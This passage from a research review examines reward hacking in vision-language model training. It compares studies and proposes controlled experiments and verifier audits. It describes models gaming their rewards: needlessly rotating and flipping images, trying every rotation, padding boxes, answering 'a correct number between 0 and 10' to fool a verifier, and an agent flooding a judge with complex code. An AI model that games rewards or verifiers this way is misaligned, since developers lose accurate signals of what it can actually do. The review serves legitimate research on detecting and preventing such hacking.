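largest fall = max over steps of (score of this step − score of next step) / score of this step

A correct response gets a reward of 1 if its largest fall is below 30% and 0.5 otherwise. A wrong response gets 0. In the example, the largest fall is from 0.8 to 0.6, or 25%, so the full solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right. A correct response with step scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.5 has a fall of 41% and gets 0.5. A possible loophole is that a response with all its reasoning in a single step has no fall to detect.

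Across six mathematics benchmarks, PS-GRPO raised the starting model's average of 54.7% by a relative 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for the outcome-only reward, a difference of about two percentage points. When the researchers raised the penalty so that a correct response with a sudden fall in its step scores received no reward, the average was 56.3%, about the same as with the outcome-only reward. The average was between 57.0% and 57.9% with the four other settings they tried, so the step scores helped only when a correct response kept some of its reward despite a sudden fall.

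The researchers describe the failure of the direct versions as reward hacking. The shorter responses make this plausible, but nobody independently checked whether the high-scoring steps were sound. A weak training signal could also explain the lower accuracy. The process reward model in Jia and colleagues' experiment also reduced accuracy.

### Rotating an image that is already upright

The exploit is easier to see in *Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025). The paper's CodeVision models write short programs to rotate, flip or crop an image before answering. The researchers had rotated or flipped many of the training images, so they knew which operation each one needed.

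The reward has three parts. The first is for a correct answer and correct format. The second, the strategy reward, is for using the required operations, crops that match the relevant region more closely, and other operations that seem to help. The third subtracts penalties for using too many turns, reaching the right answer after cropping the wrong region, and rotating or flipping an image that needs no correction.

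Without the penalties, the model learned to earn strategy rewards with actions that did not help solve the task. In one example, it correctly rotated an image by 90 degrees, then kept rotating and flipping it until it could no longer answer the question. Guo and colleagues also saw models try every rotation in turn, because one was sure to earn the reward, and keep adjusting a crop after finding the answer.

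They tested the parts of the reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model without them. The table gives accuracy in percent on text images flipped vertically, charts flipped horizontally, V* (small details in large images) and MVToolBench, their own test of combined operations.

| Training | Flipped text | Flipped charts | V* | MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 35.8 | 20.9 | 71.7 | 26.6 |
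| Full reward | 67.4 | 30.1 | 83.7 | 60.1 |
| No strategy reward | 61.5 | 28.9 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| No penalties | 66.3 | 24.3 | 71.2 | 55.9 |

Both parts helped on all four tests. But without penalties, the strategy reward did worse than no strategy reward on V* and the flipped charts, and on V* it left the model no better than its SFT checkpoint. Similarly, in SpatialThinker, an added reward for boxes did harm until the researchers limited the number of boxes.

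The version without the strategy reward still had the penalties, so it wasn't trained on outcomes alone. It achieved 72% of the full reward's improvement over the SFT checkpoint on MVToolBench. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the models performed unnecessary operations, which would have measured the exploit directly.

### Checking the model's description of the image

Two studies ask the model to describe the image before it reasons, and then reward the description. In Just, Fan and colleagues (2025), *More Than the Final Answer*, GPT-4o gives the description a 1 if it is accurate and contains enough information to solve the problem, and a 0 otherwise. The researchers compared several ways of combining this score with the answer check, which Tan and colleagues didn't do for Argos. For a response in the correct format, the rewards are:

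| Response | Outcome only | Sum | Soft gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good description | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, bad description | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer, good description | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer, bad description | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Just and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each reward on about 80,000 questions and tested it on five benchmarks. They also had GPT-4o check the reasoning in responses sampled during training. The last column gives the share of responses with correct answers whose reasoning GPT-4o judged wrong.

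| Training reward | HallusionBench (%) | Average of the other four (%) | Right answer, wrong reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.8 | 67.3 | – |
| Outcome only | 37.7 | 71.0 | 41.4 |
| Sum | 47.3 | 71.4 | 33.4 |
| Soft gate | 46.1 | 72.2 | 34.5 |
| Strict gate | 47.2 | 72.2 | 33.2 |

In the audit, the strict gate and the plain sum differ by only 0.2 points, which hardly supports Just and colleagues' argument that strict gating does the most to prevent hacking. Checking the description seems to have mattered much more than how the reward combined the scores.

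The fall from 41.4% to about 33% is the most direct evidence in these studies that a richer reward reduces unsound but rewarded responses. Its main weakness is that GPT-4o was both the judge and the training verifier, the same problem as in the chart experiment by Yao and colleagues. GPT-4o also judged about a third of the solutions with wrong answers to be correct. Some of these may have gone wrong only in the last line, but such a high share suggests that GPT-4o missed many errors.

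Most of the improvement in benchmark scores comes from HallusionBench, which tests for illusions and false assumptions. Its questions are yes/no, and Just and colleagues describe the score as plain accuracy, so the outcome-only model's 37.7% is worse than guessing. This model failed all eight attempts on 42% of the questions. It may have been consistently wrong about the images, or the judge may have been unable to find a usable answer in many responses. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The pattern was stronger in a 3-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 48.0% to 28.3% with the outcome-only reward and rose to 51.8% with the strict gate.

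The outcome-only model also wrote no descriptions, so some of the difference may come from describing the image first rather than from rewarding the description. The researchers then replaced GPT-4o with the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. This kept only about a quarter of the strict gate's lead on HallusionBench, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that visual checks help only when the verifier is reliable.

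### Is the description enough to answer the question?

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, also use the model as its own verifier, but they give it an easier task. In their method, Vision-SR1, the model describes the image, reasons and answers. It then tries to answer the same question from its description alone. If the second answer is correct, Vision-SR1 gives the description a reward of 1 and adds this to the ordinary reward for the first answer.

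This tests whether the description is sufficient, but not whether it is true. The model reads the question before writing the description, so it could include the answer, and the second attempt could copy it. If the question can be answered without the image, any description may pass. Both loopholes follow from the design, but neither is an observed result.

Unlike Just and colleagues, they trained a control model that wrote descriptions but got no reward for them, so the format can't explain the self-check's modest gains. Across eight benchmarks, the self-check raised average accuracy from 51.5% to 52.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.7% to 58.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. It helped on seven of the eight benchmarks at each size.

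The researchers then looked for what they call language shortcuts, in which the model answers correctly although its description is insufficient to answer the question. They had a different model, Gemini-2.5-flash, try to answer each question from the description. They counted a response as a shortcut if Gemini failed and the trained model answered correctly.

Li and colleagues report that the self-check lowered the average shortcut rate from 7.6% to 5.6% in the smaller model and from 7.9% to 6.7% in the larger one. Their own figures don't support the first reduction. The smaller model's results on the eight benchmarks average about 5.7% without the self-check and 5.8% with it. In the larger model, the whole reduction comes from MathVerse, where the rate fell from 15.5% to 4.7%. On the other seven benchmarks, the average rose from 6.7% to 7.1%. The results for two benchmarks may have been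 printed as fractions instead of percentages, but converting them wouldn't produce a reduction for the smaller model.

The self-check improved accuracy, but there is little sign that it reduced shortcuts in general. Gemini also applied almost the same test as the training reward, so it would have accepted a description that gave away the answer.

### Scoring perception against the truth

A program can check perception exactly when the images are artificial. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of Sudoku grids and of networks whose points the model had to colour. The model first transcribed the picture and then solved the puzzle. The richer reward was a weighted average of two scores, one for a correct transcription and one for a correct solution.

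Outcome-only training improved reasoning more than perception in both of the 2-billion-parameter models the researchers tested. They attribute this to how closely the reward tracks each skill. The reward's correlation with correct reasoning was between 0.65 and 1.00, but with correct transcription it was only between 0.34 and 0.43. A model that transcribes a grid correctly but then makes a mistake in solving it gets no reward for the transcription.

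Rewarding the transcription raised accuracy on the puzzles by up to 6.0 points. Substitutes for exact scores, such as a teacher model's judgement, gave at most 2.2 points, and the largest gain on three real-world benchmarks was 1.3 points. Too much weight on perception held back reasoning.

This is a good reason to reward perception, but it doesn't involve hacking. Better feedback on perception might also explain some of the gains in the other studies.

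### The studies side by side

The table summarises the six studies. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over benchmarks unless the table states otherwise.

| Study | Model and training data | Added terms | Compared with | Change | Evidence on exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, three sets of visual questions | Rubric criteria | Outcome only | +0.8 to +1.7 | Audit of the scorer, not the trained model |
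| *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* | URSA-8B, 15,000 mathematics questions | Penalty for a sudden fall in step scores | Outcome only | About +2 | Inferred from accuracy and length |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 40,000 questions | Strategy reward and penalties | Same reward without one part | +9.4 from strategy reward, +4.2 from penalties (MVToolBench) | Examples and lower accuracy |
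| Just and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 80,000 questions | Check of the description by GPT-4o | Outcome only, no description | +2.3 to +2.9 | Rate of wrong reasoning, judged by the training verifier |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, about 47,000 questions | Self-check of the description | Outcome only, same format | +1.1 to +1.4 | Shortcut rate, judged by a separate model |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, 16,000 puzzles per task | Correct transcription | Outcome only | Up to +6.0 (puzzles) | None; perception scored against the truth |

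This list of comparisons is incomplete. *SophiaVL-R1* (2025) adds a reward for reasoning quality and weights that reward by how trustworthy it seems, to limit hacking. *PDCR* (Yoo, 2026) rewards steps that increase the model's confidence in the correct answer, and treats perception and reasoning steps separately. Both report better benchmark results than their baselines. *AutoRubric* trains VLMs with rubrics.

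Of the six studies, only Vision-SR1 measured exploitation in the trained model with a judge that had no part in training, and that judge applied the same test used in training. Five of the six tested their models on benchmarks from outside the reinforcement-learning data, although one of these benchmarks, MVToolBench, takes its images from a dataset that also supplied training examples. In their main tests, Wu and colleagues used the same kinds of puzzle as in training.

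None of the six studies compared adding one verifier with adding several while keeping everything else the same. Li and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Just and colleagues each added a single check, and Yu and colleagues added a whole rubric at once. Guo and colleagues came closest by removing the strategy reward and the penalties separately, but both are sets of rules based on the same annotations, not independent verifiers.

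## How should the comparison be run, and what makes an out-of-domain test convincing?

To test whether aggregated rewards reduce hacking, researchers would have to train several models that differ only in their reward, then grade them with a measure not used in training. Yao and colleagues did both in their safety experiments, but their check on visual evidence only matched keywords, and they didn't compare a gated reward with a sum. The Argos comparison changed several parts of the reward at once and used one run per reward.

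The compared runs should differ only in their reward, because without a matched run, an inflated training reward could be mistaken for serious harm. An experiment on code shows this. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 250 short programming tasks. One version was rewarded for passing each task's original tests (about three), and the other for passing a separate set of about 105. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But when both versions were graded on new tasks with the larger test set, the version trained on that set was only 0.20 points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74).

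### Five rewards from one checkpoint

A similar experiment for VLMs would start every run from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same questions and number of steps. In the table, *a*, *g* and *q* are the Argos scores for the answer, grounding and reasoning.

| Run | Reward | Compared with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | *a* | SFT checkpoint | Whether there is any hacking to reduce |
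| One verifier | *a* + *g* | Outcome only | Whether a single extra check helps |
| Several, summed | *a* + (*g* + *q*)/2 | One verifier | Whether combining verifiers adds anything |
| Several, gated | The same if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 | Several, summed | Whether the gate matters |
| Shuffled | Gated, with the extra scores shuffled among correct responses | Several, gated | Whether the content of the scores matters |

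If the summed run hacks less than the outcome-only run but no less than the one-verifier run, the benefit doesn't come from combining verifiers. The summed run could also hack less than the one-verifier run only because it includes a reasoning check that is better than the grounding check. Ruling this out requires another run with *a* + *q*, and the summed run would have to hack less than the better of the two one-verifier runs.

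Dividing the extra scores by two keeps the answer's share of the maximum reward at one half. Otherwise, each added verifier would also reduce that share. Every run should use the same response format, including coordinates, because writing coordinates may help a model even if nothing rewards their accuracy.

### Why shuffle the scores?

Extra scores give GRPO a training signal when every answer in a group is right, so they could affect training even if they were meaningless. Zhang cites earlier work in which random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics test because of a bias in how GRPO limits its updates.

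In the shuffled run, the verifiers score every response as usual. A program then randomly reassigns the extra scores among the correct responses to the same question. In the earlier four-response example, Argos gave the grounded correct response an advantage of +1.43 and the ungrounded one +0.44. After shuffling, each has an even chance of either value, so both average +0.94. The group's rewards have the same spread as before, but training no longer favours the grounded response. If the gated run shows less reward hacking than the shuffled run, the difference must come from what the verifiers measured.

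The shuffle must sometimes leave the scores where they were, because with only two correct responses, forcing every score to move would always give the higher score to the worse response.

*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) used a similar control for a different method, in which a language model sees its earlier attempts and their rewards in its prompt. Replacing the true rewards with random draws from the same set of values had little effect on how much the model improved. An improvement that seems to come from the rewards can therefore occur even when they carry no information.

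### Equal tuning and longer runs

Rewards with several terms have weights to tune, which gives their designers more chances to find a good setting. Each reward should therefore get the same number of trial runs, with separate validation questions for choosing among the runs. The comparison should also test several weights, because an experiment with only one could miss effects that depend on the weight. On text-only logic problems, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the share of the reward given for correct reasoning from 0 to 1. With a share of 0, performance on one kind of problem fell below its level before reinforcement learning, and a share of 0.2 was enough to restore it.

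Training must also last long enough for a model to find a loophole. In pilot experiments for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, one exploit appeared only after more than 500 training iterations. When asked to count something, the model would answer "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the language model acting as verifier accepted it. The two-run Argos comparison stopped at step 15 and the main Argos run at about step 80, so neither provides much evidence about exploits that take this long to emerge.

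A positive control, meaning a case with a known effect, would also show whether the experiment can detect hacking at all. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that included such controls. Here, a suitable one would be a run with SpatialThinker's box score and no count limit, which is known to cause padding. If the chosen measure of hacking doesn't rise in that run, low readings in other runs are weak evidence that hacking is absent. Software can also fail silently. For example, Arunkumar and colleagues found that a ready-made GRPO library saved checkpoints that training had not changed.

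### Measuring exploitation

Hacking is a mismatch between two scores, so accuracy alone can't show it. In the outcome-only run, accuracy on in-domain questions is the reward. Accuracy on other questions can fall for several reasons, and the following pattern of results helps to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Training reward on new in-domain questions | Oracle on the same questions | Oracle on other tasks |
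|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Rises | Level or falls | Varies |
| Forgetting | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Memorising the training questions | Level | Level | Level or falls |

The oracle should apply the same standard to every run, such as whether the answer is correct and the image supports the claims used to justify it. It shouldn't give credit merely for writing coordinates, because that would favour runs trained with a reward for writing them.

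A verifier used in training can't also be the oracle, because training makes the responses it overrates more common. In one run by Arunkumar and colleagues, a flawed verifier's score reached 0.974 while the true score fell. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses one verifier to supply the training rewards and a separate "golden" one to grade new responses. It concludes that language-model training is robust to erroneous rewards. Critics of weak verifiers would expect the opposite, but the separate grader makes the conclusion much more credible.

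An oracle from a different model family than the training verifiers is less likely to share their errors, but it still needs human checks. Suppose two runs both hack on 23% of questions, and the judge catches 85% of the hacks in each. If it wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses in one run and 8% in the other, it will report hacking rates of 23.4% and 25.7%. People who don't know which run produced a response should therefore label a sample from each, including responses that the judge did not flag. Their labels allow a correction:

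true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the second run, this gives (0.257 − 0.08)/(0.85 − 0.08), or 23%. But if people check only 200 acceptable responses per run, the difference between the false-alarm rates has a margin of error of about ±5 points. That is precise enough to confirm a large difference in hacking, but not a difference of two points.

Even strict automated tests can be unreliable measures of correctness. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and could confirm errors in only about 48% of them.

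### Following the gap during training

If the model is learning to exploit the reward, the gap between reward and oracle should grow during training. In Zhang's experiment, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set was already at its long-run level within the first few steps, and untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. The model was being rewarded for errors it already made, with little sign that it had learned to make more of them.

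Comparing the gap across runs is harder because their rewards use different scales. One solution is to measure how often the reward prefers the worse of two responses, as ranked by the oracle, which Arunkumar and colleagues did before training. They count a tie as half an error, which gave their outcome-only reward an error rate of 0.504, no better than chance. Reporting ties separately would help here, because a tie gives the model no reason to prefer the worse response, whereas a wrong ranking does.

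The newly rewarded failure rate that Yao and colleagues introduced is also useful, with one change. A failure should count as new only if the SFT checkpoint answered the question acceptably and the new response earns a higher reward than the old one. Random sampling can also produce such cases. If a model fails 25% of the time on every question, about 19% of questions will go from success to failure between two samples, even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore calculate the same rate between two samples from the SFT checkpoint and subtract it from the measured rate.

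### Levels of out-of-domain test

"Out-of-domain" can mean anything from a different photograph to a different task. For example, a model might be trained to count objects in photographs using a reward that includes an object detector.

| What is new | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Counting in photographs from another source, with larger numbers of objects | Memorised images and guesses based on common answers |
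| Question types | Asking which object is nearest the door | Skills tied to the wording of counting questions |
| Tasks | Reading charts or following events in videos | Loss of other abilities |
| Reliability of the verifiers | Small, blurred or partly hidden objects that the detector mislabels | Learning to satisfy the detector |

*Same Reward, Different Skills* shows how much results can depend on the level. The model trained on coordinate scenes improved by 45 percentage points at finding described points in new, denser scenes. On those same scenes, it improved by 28 points at reading a marked value and 33 points at finding a named point, although it had trained on neither type of question. In other visual formats, it gained at most about five points. Reporting only the first result would have exaggerated how well the skill transferred.

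Images on which the verifiers fail are the most relevant test for aggregated rewards, and none of the VLM experiments described so far includes such a test. Researchers could run the detector on photographs in which people have marked the objects, and collect the ones it gets wrong. These photographs are probably hard for the VLM too, so researchers also need a comparison set that the detector gets right and on which the SFT checkpoint is as accurate as it is on the first set. If the aggregated reward improves accuracy on the comparison set but lowers it where the detector fails, the model has probably learned some of the detector's mistakes. A more direct sign would be an increase in wrong answers that match the detector's.

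A test is also more convincing if researchers couldn't have adjusted it to suit the results. *Same Reward, Different Skills* set the criteria for an acceptable main test before generating 450 new scenes for it. It also set a margin of ±5 percentage points, within which changes in grounding would count as equivalent to no change. Such a margin matters for claims that a reward does no harm, because a small experiment can easily miss a real loss.

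### Overlap with the SFT data

A test isn't out-of-domain for all of training if its questions or images appeared in the SFT data. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) says that the AI company StepFun removed benchmark questions from its SFT data by looking for exact matches and for shared sequences of 64 words or tokens.

The images need their own comparison because matching text is not enough. "How many cups are on the table?" is too short for a 64-word match, and an exact match would treat it as a duplicate even if the photographs differed. Both checks would miss a reworded question about a photograph from the SFT data. The GLM-V Team removed near-duplicate videos from its pre-training data by comparing numerical representations of the footage and the text, and the same method could compare SFT data with test data. The safest option is to take test images from a source not used in either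 stage of training.

Overlap between the test and the SFT data also makes forgetting easier to mistake for hacking, because the test then partly measures what the model remembers from that data. The patterns in the table above distinguish forgetting from hacking if the oracle also covers new counting questions.

A further run could use the outcome-only reward but mix in some of the original SFT examples. If this prevents the decline as well as the aggregated reward does, the verifiers may be helping mainly by continuing to train the model on skills it already had. Researchers should also explicitly prompt the outcome-only model for coordinates at test time. If the coordinates are accurate, the model has stopped giving them by default but can still produce them.

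### How many questions and how many runs?

Suppose one reward leads to hacking on 25% of questions and another on 23%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with separate questions for each run, the number of questions per run is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives 7.84 × 0.3646/0.0004, or about 7,150. A slightly more cautious shortcut is to use the 25% rate for both terms, which gives 7,350. Yao and colleagues used 320 prompts in their test, enough to detect a fall from 25% to about 16% with the same reliability. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates such calculations and corrects for multiple comparisons. With four planned comparisons, the strictest correction raises the required number by about 40%.

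Giving every run the same questions reduces the number, because the runs will agree on many of them. If *D* is the share of questions on which two runs differ, the formula becomes:

*n* = 7.84 × [*D* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 6% of questions are hacked only by the first run and 4% only by the second, *D* is 0.10 and about 1,950 questions are enough. The comparison then depends on the roughly 195 questions where the runs differ. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about its own results, in which fewer than twenty predictions changed in either direction under most conditions.

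Several questions about one image provide less information than the same number about different images. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping more than tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. Offsetting a threefold increase would take nine times as many questions. Sampling more responses per question also reduces the variance, but only up to a limit. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, four responses per question halve the variance, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds.

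Adding test questions can't make up for too few training runs. In *LocusRL* (2026), which trained language models to play competitive games, two methods differed on ten game records. Treating those records as independent gave a p-value of 0.002, but all ten came from a single training seed, and counting by seed gave a p-value of 1. Scores can vary between seeds even for a control with no real signal. In *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which trained a small model to imitate a group of AI agents, three seeds of a shuffled control ranged from 72.5% to 74.8% on one measure.

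The number of seeds needed depends on how much the difference between two rewards varies across seeds when both are trained with the same seeds. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, the difference in accuracy between training on real images and on gray canvases had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across four seeds. If differences in hacking rates had a standard deviation of about 2 points, detecting an average difference of 2 points would take ten seeds per reward, or 50 training runs for five rewards, however many questions each model was tested on. Five seeds would be enough to detect a difference of 5 points, which is a more realistic target and more likely to matter in practice.

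### How developers test their reward systems

Companies that train VLMs rarely have time for such an experiment, and mostly look for faults in the verifiers. The GLM-V Team uses a separate verifier for each domain. For example, its chart verifier accepts numerical answers that differ slightly from the reference, and its mathematics verifier uses software that recognises equivalent expressions. The model must put its final answer between special markers, because language models asked to find the answer in long or repetitive responses often extracted the wrong part. The team also rewrites multiple-choice questions as fill-in questions to reduce the reward from lucky guesses. It recommends unit tests for each domain that run the verifier on typical responses whose correct scores are known.

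The team's reported results show why every domain needs this care. The team trained one model with a carefully tuned verifier for science and mathematics and rougher ones for other questions. On questions with several images, the model found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier. After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped growing and scores on related benchmarks fell sharply, despite the well-tuned verifier for those subjects. Tracking only the domain with the weak verifier would not have revealed this damage.

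StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* divides tasks by whether their answers can be checked. For checkable tasks, StepFun compares boxes and points with their true positions and judges other answers with a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which also penalises correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. For open-ended tasks, a reward model compares each response with one from a stronger model. StepFun then applies penalties intended to limit reward hacking. A response loses all its reward if it contains invented references or links, and part of its reward if it is in the wrong language or sounds more certain than is justified.

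A response with invented references scores zero, regardless of its other qualities. StepFun also had GPT-OSS-120B check each prompt four times and kept only those for which all four results agreed. This removes prompts on which the judge is inconsistent, but not those on which it makes the same mistake every time.

Outside these companies, researchers have proposed broader audits before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the verifier (running it on many unusual inputs) and comparing strict and permissive versions of it. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted well the tasks on which models would later receive undeserved reward (a rank correlation of 0.80), but not how much harm that reward would do. A VLM equivalent would be to sample responses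 from the SFT checkpoint and have people check the highest-scoring ones.

Such audits can miss behaviour that appears only during training. While training an agent for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, researchers saw the agent fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and led to false passes. Adding a style check stopped the exploit. The researchers also tested the verifier on correct solutions they had altered in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict.
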